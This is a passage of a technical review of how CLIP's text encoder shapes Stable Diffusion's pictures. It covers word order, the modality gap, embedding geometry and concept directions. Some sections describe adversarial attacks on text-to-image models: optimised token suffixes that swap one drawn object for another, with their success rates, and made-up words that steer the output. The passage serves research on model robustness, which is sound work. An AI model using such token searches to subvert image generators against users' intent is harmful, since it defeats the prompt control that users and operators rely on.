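CLIP scored above chance on all four tests, so it does not ignore word order entirely. The gains from fine-tuning are good evidence that the choice of rivals in the batch affects how much CLIP uses word order. But those gains may not extend far beyond sentences like those used in the fine-tuning. When Kang and colleagues tried the fine-tuned model on a separate test of spatial relations, it scored 33.2%, against 31.9% for an ordinary CLIP model and 25% for guessing.

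Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words in entire collections of captions and had several models match the captions with their images, but most of the models lost little accuracy. Since CLIP is trained on the same kind of matching, they concluded that a model can reach a low contrastive loss without using word order. They also cite a more direct test, *A Fistful of Words* (Tejankar et al., 2021), in which models trained on bags of words instead of captions were not much worse at classifying images.

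But CLIP's text vectors contain more about word order than these matching tests suggest. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers to identify, from the text vector alone, which colour or other attribute belonged to which object in phrases such as "blue cylinder and red cube". The classifiers were 99% to 100% accurate on combinations absent from their training data. When CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped for images from the same collections, it was only 50% to 56% accurate.

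As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to recognise which attributes were present, with no reward for linking them to objects. Classifiers still recovered the links from the text vectors 85% of the time, so a transformer's output retains some information about word order even when training gives it no use. CLIP's difficulty in linking attributes to objects seems to come largely from how its text and image vectors are aligned. Applying a linear transformation to the text vectors, with both encoders unchanged, considerably improved the matching between text and images.

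Bag-of-words matching mainly makes the encoder underreact. If the encoder ignored word order, rearranging the prompt would not change the embedding. Bag-of-words matching could also contribute indirectly to overreaction. If each word adds its own meaning to the vector almost regardless of its grammatical role, one added word can move the vector towards something the whole sentence does not describe. That would fit the tractors that Zhang and colleagues got by adding a manufacturer's name, but none of the experiments on word order measured such a shift.

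### The gap between text and image vectors

Liang and colleagues computed CLIP's vectors for 5,000 photographs and their captions. All these vectors have length 1, and the average image vector was 0.82 away from the average text vector. They traced this gap partly to the random weights that each encoder has before training. An untrained network maps very different inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two encoders with different random weights start with different cones.

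The loss then keeps the two groups of vectors apart. When Liang and colleagues moved them closer together in the trained model, the loss rose at CLIP's temperature of 1/100, though not at much higher temperatures. They also trained two small models from scratch. In one, the gap between the groups grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they removed nearly all of the gap before training, and it grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

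The cause of the modality gap is still disputed. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists proposed causes including the starting weights, the loss, mismatched pairs, too little training, and captions that contain less information than their images. In *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe eliminated several of the other proposed causes in an idealised experiment and still found a gap, so they attribute it to contrastive training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in models like CLIP.

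Whatever its cause, the gap on its own does not make a model sensitive to small changes in the text. To see why, write each image vector as x = m + x′, where m is the average image vector. Suppose that a typing error moves the text vector from y to y + δ. The difference between the scores of images a and b then changes by

δ · (xₐ − x_b) = δ · (x′ₐ − x′_b).

The average m cancels, so moving all the image vectors further from the text vectors by the same amount would not change the typing error's effect on the ranking of the images. This holds only approximately for CLIP, which scales its vectors back to length 1, but it shows that sensitivity depends on differences within each group, not on the distance between the groups.

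Liang and colleagues got mixed results from changing the modality gap, though Tran and Rossetto cite them for the claim that reducing it consistently improves performance. On three of five tasks, widening the gap gave the best accuracy, and most changes in accuracy were small. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, two studies that narrowed the gap after training also found that this can make performance worse.

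### The thin shell

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined CLIP's vectors before they are scaled to length 1, mainly using the ViT-B/32 version and captioned photographs from COCO. After they subtracted the average image vector from the image vectors, the lengths averaged 7.59, with a standard deviation of only 0.44. The image vectors therefore form a thin shell, with practically none near the centre. The spread differs between directions, which makes the shell an ellipsoid. Text vectors form their own shell. The distance from the origin to the shell's centre is 1.03 times the shell's typical radius for text and 0.94 times for images. The larger ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.x uses, also has two thin shells.

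A thin shell is common in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, so its thinness tells us little about CLIP in particular. For example, a random vector of 512 independent entries, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, almost always has a length close to √512, or about 22.6, because the entries' deviations average out.

The position of the shell is more informative, but Levi and Gilboa argue that moving the shell away from the origin reduces the effect of small changes on cosine similarity. Their argument counts against using the shell's position to explain sensitivity. If the text shell has radius r and its centre is 1.03r from the origin, a typical vector has a length of about √(1 + 1.03²) r = 1.44r. A sideways movement of 0.1r then turns the vector by about 4.0°, compared with 5.7° if the shell were centred on the origin.

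This softening can help during training because a batch may contain several captions that fit the same image, but the loss treats all but one as wrong. A vector near the average has moderate similarity to many others, which avoids large penalties in ambiguous cases. Levi and Gilboa found that common scenes lie closer to the average than unusual ones, and that the loss was close to its minimum with the shells in their trained positions.

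Tran and Rossetto suggest that the shell may make it easier for a small shift to change the result. However, the offset reduces the angle between a caption and its misspelled version, which could soften the effect of a typing error. This does not prove that CLIP is stable, because the offset also reduces the angles between captions with different meanings. A typing error may therefore be just as large relative to those differences as it would be without the offset. The experiments establish the shape of the shell but do not show that it causes overreaction.

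### What one shared space can represent

Kang and colleagues make a more ambitious claim. They argue that a space in which every text and every image has a single vector of length 1 cannot describe objects properly and also represent attributes, spatial relations or negation properly. For attributes, their proof starts with an image of two objects, such as a car and a ball. Its vector should be more similar to those of the two objects than to the vector of any absent object. The researchers turn this into an optimisation problem, which has the solution

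i(car, ball) = [i(car) + i(ball)] / ‖i(car) + i(ball)‖,

where i stands for an image's vector. They then represent a red car as the vector for a car with a small addition in the direction of the text vector t(red), and treat a black ball in the same way. The two together give a vector in the direction of

(1 − δ)[i(car) + i(ball)] + p t(red) + q t(black),

where δ, p and q are fixed numbers. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum. The vector thus records two objects and two colours but not which colour belongs to which object.

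The proof depends heavily on turning the requirement into an optimisation problem. Many vectors are more similar to a car and a ball than to anything else, but the proof covers only the one that maximises a particular sum. A slightly different vector could still meet the requirement and also record which object is red. The proof also assumes that the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel when added up, whereas trained CLIP's vectors cluster around an average far from the origin. In practice, Koishigarina and colleagues' classifiers could tell exchanged captions apart almost perfectly. The proof explains well what goes wrong if meanings simply add up, but it doesn't show that every shared space must work that way.

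Kang and colleagues also built a scoring method that keeps all the text encoder's vectors instead of the single summary vector. It compares each vector with each patch of the image, and a small trained network scores the resulting grid. Its accuracy on the test of spatial relations was 63.7%, compared with 30.5% for the underlying CLIP model. The original vectors for words such as "left of" contributed mostly noise, so the method also replaces them with fixed random ones. The gain therefore doesn't come only from keeping more vectors.

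If two prompts with different meanings have the same vector, swapping them doesn't change the output. The limits that Kang and colleagues describe would therefore make a model react too little to changes in the prompt. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, report errors of this kind in unCLIP, a model that draws from a CLIP image vector. unCLIP struggled more with "a red cube on top of a blue cube" than GLIDE, an earlier model without such a vector. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's vector does not explicitly link attributes to objects. A model can fail to follow the prompt in this way even if small changes to the prompt hardly affect it.

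### How strongly CLIP reacts to small edits

Tran and Rossetto measured overreaction directly, but in image search rather than image generation. They took 190 queries from TRECVID, a series of public evaluations of video search, and had seven CLIP-type models rank about a million video stills by their similarity to each query. They then edited the queries and compared the new rankings with the old. The edits included typing errors, changes to punctuation and capital letters, keyword-only versions, synonyms and paraphrases.

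The researchers define instability as 1 minus the rank-biased overlap, which measures how well two rankings agree and gives more weight to the top. Instability should be 0 for identical rankings and 1 for rankings with nothing in common. A statistical model fitted to all the results put the baseline instability at 0.568. The formula printed in the paper cannot have produced this number, because it gives about 0.95 even for identical rankings. If the researchers used the standard formula, 0.568 means the two rankings shared about 43% of their entries, averaged over the top entry, the top two, the top three and so on, with more weight on the shorter lists.

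Small edits to the characters changed the rankings least, though even adding a full stop had some effect. Reducing a query to its keywords or nouns changed the rankings more, and synonyms and paraphrases also left very little overlap with the original rankings. Shuffling the remaining words made less difference than removing words, as one would expect from bag-of-words matching.

The researchers' main conclusion concerns a second measure, which they call brittleness:

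B = log(instability × D / d).

Here d is the distance between the vectors of the original and edited queries, and D is the average distance between different queries. Brittleness was highest for small edits to the characters, and Tran and Rossetto conclude from this that CLIP overreacts most to trivial changes. But dividing by d favours this result. Suppose instability grew with the square root of d in the same way for every kind of edit. An edit that moved the vector a hundredth as far as another would cause a tenth of the instability, yet its ratio of instability to distance would be ten times as high. Punctuation edits could therefore have the highest brittleness even if the encoder responded to them no differently from any other change. Comparing different kinds of edit that move the vector equally far would avoid the problem.

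Most of the models convert text to lower case, so capital letters did not change their rankings at all. Any brittleness to capital letters must come from the other models. Stable Diffusion 1.x also converts prompts to lower case, so capital letters do not affect it.

Image search probably exaggerates small shifts. Among a million stills, many will have almost the same similarity to a query, so a tiny movement of the text vector can reorder them. The instability of 0.568 is therefore not a measure of the share of pictures that would change in Stable Diffusion. None of the seven models uses the text encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.x, although one, a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B, is the same type as the encoder in 2.x. A model retrained on altered characters and another with a large language model as its text encoder were among the most stable.

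### What carries over to Stable Diffusion

Most of these measurements concern CLIP's summary vector, which Stable Diffusion 1.x does not read in that form. For "a photo of a cat", the end token is at position 6 and the summary vector is

s = P e₆ / ‖P e₆‖,

where e₆ is the text encoder's output at that position and P is a learned matrix that projects it into the space shared with images. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the outputs e₀ to e₇₆ without the projection and without scaling them to length 1.

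CLIP's loss depends only on s, so it constrains the other outputs unevenly. Because of the causal mask, the 70 vectors at the padding positions in this example had no influence on the loss. The final vector for "cat" had none either, because the last layer computes the vector at the end token from the previous layer's outputs. Training adjusted the weights that produce these vectors to improve the vector at the end token, and the denoising network later learned to use them as they were. Stable Diffusion 2.x reads the penultimate layer, where the vector for "cat" does contribute to s. Measuring how much each position affects the picture would require experiments on the denoising network.

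Anything a linear classifier can read from the summary vector P e₆ must also be present in e₆, because the projection cannot add information. So if the encoder in version 1.x behaves like the one Koishigarina and colleagues tested, Stable Diffusion receives the information about which colour belongs to which object. However, information missing from the summary vector may still be present before the projection or at other positions. CLIP's poor scores at matching exchanged captions therefore do not show that Stable Diffusion's prompt embedding lacks word order. For the same reason, Kang and colleagues' argument about single vectors does not apply to a model that reads 77 of them.

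The gap between CLIP's text and image vectors is unlikely to cause the sensitivity. The gap matters when a model trained on one kind of vector receives the other. When Ramesh and colleagues passed text vectors to a decoder trained on image vectors, the pictures had an FID of 16.55. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. A small decoder trained on text vectors from the start had an FID of 9.16. Stable Diffusion's denoising network was also trained on a text encoder's output, and it receives no CLIP image vector when it draws from a prompt.

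It is less clear whether the shell also exists before the projection, because Levi and Gilboa measured it afterward, and the projection can stretch some directions and shrink others. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between the text vectors of different captions, apparently before the projection, so some clustering probably exists there too. But cross-attention multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, which could enlarge the directions in which ordinary captions barely differ. A small angle between two prompts in CLIP's space therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the picture.

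The loss places no requirement on unfamiliar strings, and Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x use frozen encoders trained with it. The best evidence that this matters for the pictures is the five-character experiment on version 1.4. Zhuang and colleagues chose strings only for moving the summary vector, and these changed the pictures far more than random strings did. The chosen strings also changed the vectors at the padding positions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of those vectors from that of the end token. It also doesn't show that an encoder trained with a different loss would have been more stable. The idea that the contrastive loss led to the missing bicycle remains a plausible conjecture.

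## How are visual concepts arranged in the embedding space?

CLIP's training gives words for similar things vectors that point in similar directions, although its loss does not fix where any particular word's vector lies. If one direction leads from "dog" towards "cat", a perturbation along it can change the animal in the image, while one of the same length in another direction may change almost nothing. Token embeddings and prompt embeddings each have their own arrangement of concepts.

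### Direction and length

Kim and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of a few words among CLIP's token embeddings using two measures. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, while cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them.

| Word | Nearest by cosine similarity | Nearest by Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| apple | apples, fruit, peach, pear | an invisible formatting character, altrin, lestwe, heartnews |
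| study | studies, studying, research, bookclub | a Korean letter, texanscheer, asober, instaweatherpro |
| writing | writer, write, written, writ | phdlife, poetryday, tomorrowspaper, urstrulymahesh |

Nearly all the cosine neighbours are related in meaning, while the Euclidean ones are mostly hashtags and fragments. Euclidean distance still reflects meaning somewhat, since "phdlife" and "poetryday" are loosely related to writing. Three words are also a small sample.

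Kim and colleagues suggest that the odd neighbours merely have a similar length to the word in question. The geometry points to a slightly different reason. For two vectors a and b at an angle θ,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ.

Suppose the vector for "apple" has length 0.4. An unrelated token whose vector has length 0.25, at the short end of the usual range, and a cosine of 0.1 with "apple" is 0.45 away. A related word of length 0.4 is closer than that only if its cosine with "apple" is above 0.37. Short vectors are therefore fairly close to everything, and rare strings may be closer to "apple" than "pear" is simply because their vectors are short.

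The design of the text encoder gives another reason to expect direction to matter more than length. Each layer first applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the result to a fixed length:

LN(x) = √d · Cx / ‖Cx‖.

Here d is the number of entries and C subtracts the mean. Multiplying x by a positive number s scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so LN(sx) = LN(x).

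The encoder's input is the token embedding plus a position vector p. If the token embedding has length m and direction v, then

LN(mv + p) = LN(v + p/m).

The only remaining effect of the length m is to set the weight of the position relative to the word. The position term is 2.5p when m = 0.4 and 0.05p when m = 20, which is a typical length for a vector learned by textual inversion.

The layer then adds its result to the vector as it was before normalisation:

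xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(LN(xₗ)).

Because the input to Fₗ always has the same size, its output cannot exceed some maximum length Bₗ. One layer can therefore turn the vector by at most arcsin(Bₗ/‖xₗ‖), as long as Bₗ is smaller than ‖xₗ‖. Adding up the layers, Kim and colleagues prove that the total turn is at most

(π/2) · S / (‖x₀‖ − S),

where S is the sum of all the Bₗ and ‖x₀‖ must be larger than S. As the input gets longer, the limit approaches zero. An extremely long vector would pass through the encoder with its direction unchanged, whatever the other words were.

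Real learned embeddings are less extreme. They turn by an average of 21° per layer, which adds up to about 250° over 12 layers. Any limit on the sum of these turns must be at least that large, and it rules nothing out because two directions can't differ by more than 180°. The measured difference from embeddings of ordinary length is therefore better evidence than the proof.

Within the ordinary range, the length of a token embedding seems to matter little. When Kim and colleagues changed it moderately, the pictures stayed mostly the same. They then built Directional Textual Inversion, a version of textual inversion that keeps the length at the vocabulary's average and learns only the direction. Each training step removes the part of the gradient that points along the direction vector, updates the vector using the rest, and rescales it to length 1. A weak constant pull towards an ordinary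 word, such as "dog" for a particular dog, keeps the direction from drifting.

The method was tested mainly on Stable Diffusion XL, with 160 images per object. One score compares the generated object with the reference photographs, and the other measures how well the picture fits the prompt.

| Learned vector | Likeness to the object | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 |
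| The same vector, shortened after training | 0.243 | 0.466 |
| Direction only, average length | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| Direction only, length 5 | 0.383 | 0.373 |
| Direction only, shortest length in the vocabulary | 0.030 | 0.074 |

Learning the direction at an ordinary length gave the best fit to the prompt but a somewhat weaker likeness. The table also shows that direction carries the meaning of a token embedding only when the length stays within a certain range. Shortening a learned vector without changing its direction reduced the likeness by more than half. At the shortest length in the vocabulary, the method failed completely, perhaps because p/m becomes so large that the position outweighs the word.

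The advantage is less clear on older versions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Directional Textual Inversion scored 0.418 for likeness and 0.554 for fit, compared with 0.408 and 0.579 for the method of Alaluf and colleagues. Their method also fixes the length of the learned vector, so the two should nearly tie if controlling the length is what helps.

Kim and colleagues also moved gradually from one learned direction to another along the surface of the sphere. Between a dog and a teapot, the model drew teapots that looked more and more like the dog. Straight-line mixtures of ordinary textual-inversion vectors often produced nothing coherent in between. Of the nine mixing ratios they show, seven lie between 0.35 and 0.65, chosen to show the change better. Most of the change probably happens in that range, so equal steps along the path don't change the picture by equal amounts.

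### Differences as concept directions

In older word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" famously leads close to "queen". The prompt embedding allows similar arithmetic. To find a direction for age, a program encodes "an old person" and "a young person", takes the output vector at "person" from each, and subtracts:

Δ = e("an old person") − e("a young person").

Both vectors are at the same position and belong to the same noun, so what the two prompts have in common largely cancels. Averaging Δ over many such pairs reduces the influence of any one wording. The program can then change the vector for a person in another prompt:

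e′ = e + αΔ.

A positive α makes the person older and a negative one makes them younger. Because of the causal mask, the describing word has to come before the noun to affect the noun's vector. For "a person in a red hat" and "a person in a blue hat", the vectors at "person" are identical, so their difference is zero. The subtraction also keeps every other difference between the two prompts. For example, expensive cars in photographs are often newer than cheap ones, so a direction for price may also change the car's age.

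In *DOS*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2025) subtracted the vector for "bread" from the vector for "chocolate" and added the result to the vector for "pretzel". The model had drawn a bread-like pretzel, and now drew one coated in chocolate. Given only the prompt "A camel", the model drew a camel in a desert. This time they added "Arctic" minus "Desert" to the end-token vector and the pooled vector instead, and the model drew the camel in a snowy landscape. These are single examples, and adding the whole difference between two words is not a small change to the embedding.

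Stable Diffusion XL often omits or blends objects when a prompt names several, such as "a carrot and an ice cream cone". In the main experiment in *DOS*, Byun and colleagues took the vector for each object from a prompt that named it alone. They added the difference "carrot" minus "ice cream cone" to the vector for "carrot", and the opposite difference to the vector for "ice cream cone". They scaled each difference according to how easily the two objects get mixed up. A vision-language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether every object was present and intact in 200 images per test.

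| Prompts | Unchanged | Noun vectors changed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects of similar shape | 48.0% | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two objects of similar texture | 58.0% | 64.0% | 71.5% |
| Two objects from different surroundings | 46.0% | 51.0% | 68.5% |
| Three or four animals | 23.0% | 30.0% | 48.0% |

The last column includes changes to the end token and the pooled vector. The researchers computed these changes by subtracting a prompt with "mixed with" from one with "separated from". With 200 images, the standard error of a difference between two of these percentages is about 5 points. Changing the nouns alone gives gains of one or two standard errors in each test. These gains average 7 points over the four tests, which is nearly three times the standard error of that average if the images are independent. The full method's gains are far larger, and it also scored higher than the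 unchanged model in all four tests with two other automatic judges.

To tell whether the gains come from the direction of each difference vector, one would want to compare it with a random vector of the same length. Byun and colleagues came close to this by reversing the vectors' sign, which leaves their length unchanged. The objects then mixed more instead of less, though the evidence for this consists of pictures for four prompts. Doubling the vectors' strength sometimes made the pictures unpredictable.

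### A small step across a boundary

A three-dimensional example shows how a modest step can change the object. Let the vectors for two concepts be

dog = (3, 1, 0), cat = (3, −1, 0),

and let a prompt have the vector x = (3, 0.6, 0). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with "dog" and 0.87 with "cat", so the dog is the nearest concept. The direction from dog to cat is (0, −2, 0). A step of length 0.8 in that direction gives

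x′ = (3, −0.2, 0),

which has a similarity of 0.93 with "dog" and 0.97 with "cat". The nearest concept has changed, although x and x′ are only 15° apart and have a similarity of 0.97 with each other.

A random step of the same length usually leaves dog as the nearest concept. The nearest concept depends only on the sign of the second entry, so it changes only if the step lowers that entry by more than 0.6. In three dimensions, the second entry of a random step of length 0.8 is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8, so it falls below −0.6 with probability 0.2/1.6, or one in eight. In 768 dimensions, this almost never happens, because a random step has only a tiny component in any given direction.

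The effect of a step also depends on where it starts. From the dog's vector, the same step towards the cat lowers the second entry from 1 to 0.2, and the result is still a dog. A small perturbation of the prompt embedding can remove the object from the image when the prompt lies close to a boundary, yet leave it there for another prompt for the same object. The denoising network does not simply pick the nearest concept, though, and its boundaries need not lie halfway between two words.

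### When a concept can first be drawn

Between the token embeddings and the prompt embedding lie all the layers of the text encoder. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, made these intermediate stages visible by stopping the encoder early. If hˡ stands for the vectors at all positions after layer l, they generate the picture

I = Diff(LN(hˡ)),

where LN is the encoder's own final normalisation and Diff the rest of the model. The method needs no extra training. Toker and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose CLIP encoder has 24 layers by their count, and to DeepFloyd, a model that uses the language model T5-XXL as its text encoder. They drew pictures from every fourth layer with four seeds each, and people and GPT-4V answered about 66,000 questions on what the pictures showed.

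Most of the reported layer numbers are for DeepFloyd's T5, where single objects became recognisable between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects between 20 and 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8 and "A yellow dolphin" by layer 16, but "A pink snail and an orange donut" was correct only at layer 24. For "A cake on a cloud", earlier layers had both concepts but not their relation, and gave a cake decorated with a cloud. Later layers gave a cake with clouds as frosting.

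With CLIP's encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, prompts with two coloured objects produced both objects before both colours, whereas with T5 the colours often came first. Rare animals also took shape less gradually with CLIP. Its first meaningful picture already looked much like the final animal, and later layers mostly refined it, while T5's pictures showed first some animal, then a mammal, then the right species.

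Word order also mattered more in CLIP than in T5. Toker and colleagues compared captions in which the first of two nouns grammatically governs the second with captions in which the reverse is true. In CLIP, the first noun appeared at an earlier layer than the second in 58% and 55% of cases for the two kinds of caption, and the second appeared earlier in 24% and 28%. In T5, the governing noun tended to appear at an earlier layer regardless of its position in the caption. CLIP's causal mask could contribute to its pattern, since it prevents the vector at the first noun from containing anything about the second, but the comparison doesn't separate the mask's effect from the effects of other differences between the encoders.

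These results come mainly from prompts for which all the pictures from the last layer were correct, so they describe how successful concepts develop. They also depend on the denoising network, which learned from finished prompt embeddings. If it draws nothing recognisable from layer 4, the concept may still be present there in a form the network can't use. It is safer to infer that a concept is present when the picture shows it. If a cow appears at layer 8, the vectors at that layer already point in directions that the denoising network treats as a cow, and the remaining layers don't need to move them far.

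Later layers can also spoil a concept. For simple prompts with one coloured object or two objects in a spatial relation, about 80% of failed prompts had produced a correct picture at some earlier layer. For prompts with two coloured objects, in 70% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's failures, at least one object had not appeared in the right colour at any earlier layer. In the other 30%, each object had been right at some earlier layer, but the encoder did not combine them.

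### Text distance and image distance

If concepts were evenly spread, the distance between two prompt embeddings would predict how different their pictures are. Witteveen and Andrews (2022) tested this on the August 2022 release of Stable Diffusion in *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models*. They kept the seed and a base prompt fixed, added more than 2,000 different words and phrases, and generated over 15,000 images. To compare prompts, they joined all 77 of the encoder's output vectors into one long vector and computed the cosine similarity. To compare images, they used LPIPS and a related measure based on VGG. Both measures compare the features that a trained vision network finds in two pictures.

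| Added words | Text similarity | Image similarity, LPIPS | Image similarity, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptors | 0.839 | 0.664 | 0.646 |
| Artists' names | 0.627 | 0.465 | 0.530 |
| Nouns | 0.200 | 0.512 | 0.513 |

LPIPS normally measures difference, but Witteveen and Andrews label these figures as similarities, which fits their observation that descriptors change the picture least. Descriptors also move the prompt embedding least. Nouns move the embedding much further than artists' names do, yet by LPIPS the names change the picture more. Compared with descriptors, artists' names lower the text similarity by 0.21 and the image similarity by 0.20, while nouns lower them by 0.64 and 0.15. By the VGG measure, nouns change the picture slightly more than names do.

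Phrases within the same group differed in their effect. "Ambient lighting" could change the content considerably, while "beautiful volumetric lighting" had little effect. Often, repeating a word did nothing, but repeating "minimalist" removed detail from the background. The subject began to change only when the word appeared five times.

Part of the mismatch may come from how Witteveen and Andrews measured the text. They compared the two embeddings position by position, so inserting a word early in the prompt shifts all later words, and the measure ends up comparing different words. The similarity can then fall even if the meaning hardly changes. They also plotted text differences against image differences for individual prompts and found a relationship, which was weaker when they measured the text with a separate sentence encoder instead of CLIP. They give no correlation coefficient. Text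 distance is a rough guide to how much the picture will change. It can distinguish an adjective from a noun but can't predict the effect of a particular word.

### Replacing A by B and B by A

Distance has another limitation as an explanation, because it is the same in both directions. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, found that replacement is not. Working with Stable Diffusion 2.1-base, they searched for five tokens that, added after a prompt, would turn one object into another while the rest of the scene stayed the same. The search raises

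cos(H(target), H(x)) − cos(H(original), H(x)),

where x is the changed prompt and H joins the encoder's output vectors into one long vector, as Witteveen and Andrews did. The researchers ran the search ten times for each replacement and generated five images from each result. A run counted as a success if at least three of the five images matched the target sentence.

| Scene | Replacement | Success | Reverse replacement | Success |
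|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | horse → swan | 90% | swan → horse | 0% |
| In the sky at sunset | plane → hot air balloon | 80% | hot air balloon → plane | 0% |
| Swimming in an aquarium | fish → turtle | 90% | turtle → fish | 0% |
| Dancing in the rain | human → robot | 60% | robot → human | 0% |
| On a mountain | cabin → backpack | 90% | backpack → cabin | 20% |
| Reading in a library | man → woman | 70% | woman → man | 50% |

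Ten runs are few, but the difference between 0 and 9 successes is too large to attribute to chance. Some pairs are symmetric. A man and a woman could each replace the other, while with a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest, neither could replace the other. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, classified the images as successes or failures, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges in 86% of a sample of 200.

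The search often put the target's name or a synonym among the added tokens, so these prompts usually name both objects. The causal mask prevents the added tokens from changing the vector at the original noun. In many cases, then, the test shows which of two named objects the model draws when a few well-chosen tokens support the later one. Two added tokens were enough to turn a red panda in a forest into a car, but turning a guitar in a music shop into a piano took all five.

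Shahgir and colleagues looked for properties that predict success. A language model's estimate of how plausible each target sentence was had practically no correlation with success (0.05), although the researchers had first expected natural-sounding targets to be easier. The image model's ability to draw the target from an ordinary prompt correlated weakly with success (0.28).

A third property did somewhat better. The researchers replaced the noun with a padding token, as in "A ___ swimming in a lake", and took the resulting embedding as a baseline for what the model tends to draw in that scene. They then compared how close the original and the target sentence are to this baseline:

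D = cos(H(original), H(baseline)) − cos(H(target), H(baseline)).

The formula in their paper reverses the two terms, but their examples fit only the order used here, in which a negative D means the target is nearer to the baseline. For the aquarium, the baseline favours the turtle, even though most people would expect a fish. The correlation between D and success was −0.39.

They combined D with the model's ability to draw the target, which they counted as high if at least 90% of 64 ordinary attempts succeeded.

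| Ability to draw the target | Nearer to the baseline | Success, 100 hand-written replacements | Success, 1,000 automatic replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Target | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| High | Original | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| Low | Target | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| Low | Original | 4.7% | 8.7% |

Both properties help predict success in both collections, but the baseline has a much weaker effect in the larger, automatic one. Averaged over easy and hard targets, the success rate for the hand-written replacements was 40% when the target was nearer and 12% when the original was nearer. For the automatic replacements, the rates were about 23% and 14%. Shahgir and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to flaws in the automatic collection, where some sentence pairs describe almost the same picture. The hand-written pairs may also have been unusually favourable.

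The distance between A and B alone cannot explain these results, because it is the same whether the swan or the horse comes first and so would predict the same success rate both ways. D also depends on a third point, the baseline, and changes sign when the original and the target swap places, so it can predict different success rates. It only partially explains the results, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in success.

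An asymmetry would also arise if the boundary between two concepts lay closer to one of them. In the three-dimensional example, if the network switched from dog to cat where the second entry is 0.5 instead of 0, a step of just over 0.5 would turn the dog at 1 into a cat, but it would take a step of 1.5 to turn the cat at −1 into a dog. On this reading, the swan occupies a larger region than the horse when the scene is a lake, and the baseline roughly indicates which region is larger. The search could also contribute, since the vocabulary may contain tokens that lead towards "swan" more directly than any that lead towards "horse".

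## Why do invented words produce definite pictures?

In the searches that replaced one object with another, the resulting tokens often named the new object. But text-to-image models can also draw something recognisable from an invented word.

### The hidden-vocabulary claim

The debate began with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. It uses the unCLIP design and, like Stable Diffusion, reads prompts through a CLIP text encoder. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) could only send the model prompts and look at the results. They asked for scenes containing writing, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. DALL-E 2 spelled badly and produced gibberish, which they typed back in as a new prompt. One gibberish word produced pictures of vegetables, and a two-word phrase produced pictures of birds. They concluded that the model seemed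 to have a hidden vocabulary. When they put "eating" between the bird phrase and another that seemed to mean bugs, some pictures showed birds eating bugs.

The claim was weaker than the paper's title suggests, and Daras and Dimakis acknowledged this. The bug phrase produced bugs or pests in only about half of the images, and mostly other animals in the rest. Some of the gibberish produced random pictures, and finding a dependable phrase took a lot of experimenting. The match between the gibberish and the original scene was also loose. To explain the birds, Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their vegetables, but by that standard almost anything on a farm would have counted as a match.

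Others had mixed results. IFLScience's *Text-to-image AI has created its own secret language, researcher claims* reports that the research analyst Benjamin Hilton repeated the experiment with a scene of two talking whales and got a subtitle that was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". Adding "3D render" to some of the published phrases changed what they produced, but the bird phrase gave him birds every time. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* cautioned that people had picked the published images from many, and that outsiders couldn't examine the model.

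Daras and Dimakis guessed that CLIP's text encoder gives the bird phrase a vector close to that of "bird". That would explain the pictures, but not how a meaningless phrase got such a vector.

### Fragments shared with real words

*DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* recounts one Twitter user's explanation that if "apo" and "plo" are common in the Latin names of birds, a word containing both would produce birds. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) found that when CLIP's tokenizer splits the phrase, its initial tokens are shared with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of the swift and weaver families. Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelled foreign words and found none, but two words can share a fragment without one being a misspelling of the other.

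Millière offers this only as a possible and perhaps partial explanation. A better test is to build new words from chosen fragments and see what the model draws. Millière joined pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for the same thing, and DALL-E 2 drew the intended birds, butterflies, rabbits and cliffs. The sample pictures for most of these hybrids were not selected for success, but Millière gives no success rates and no comparison with scrambled versions of the same letters.

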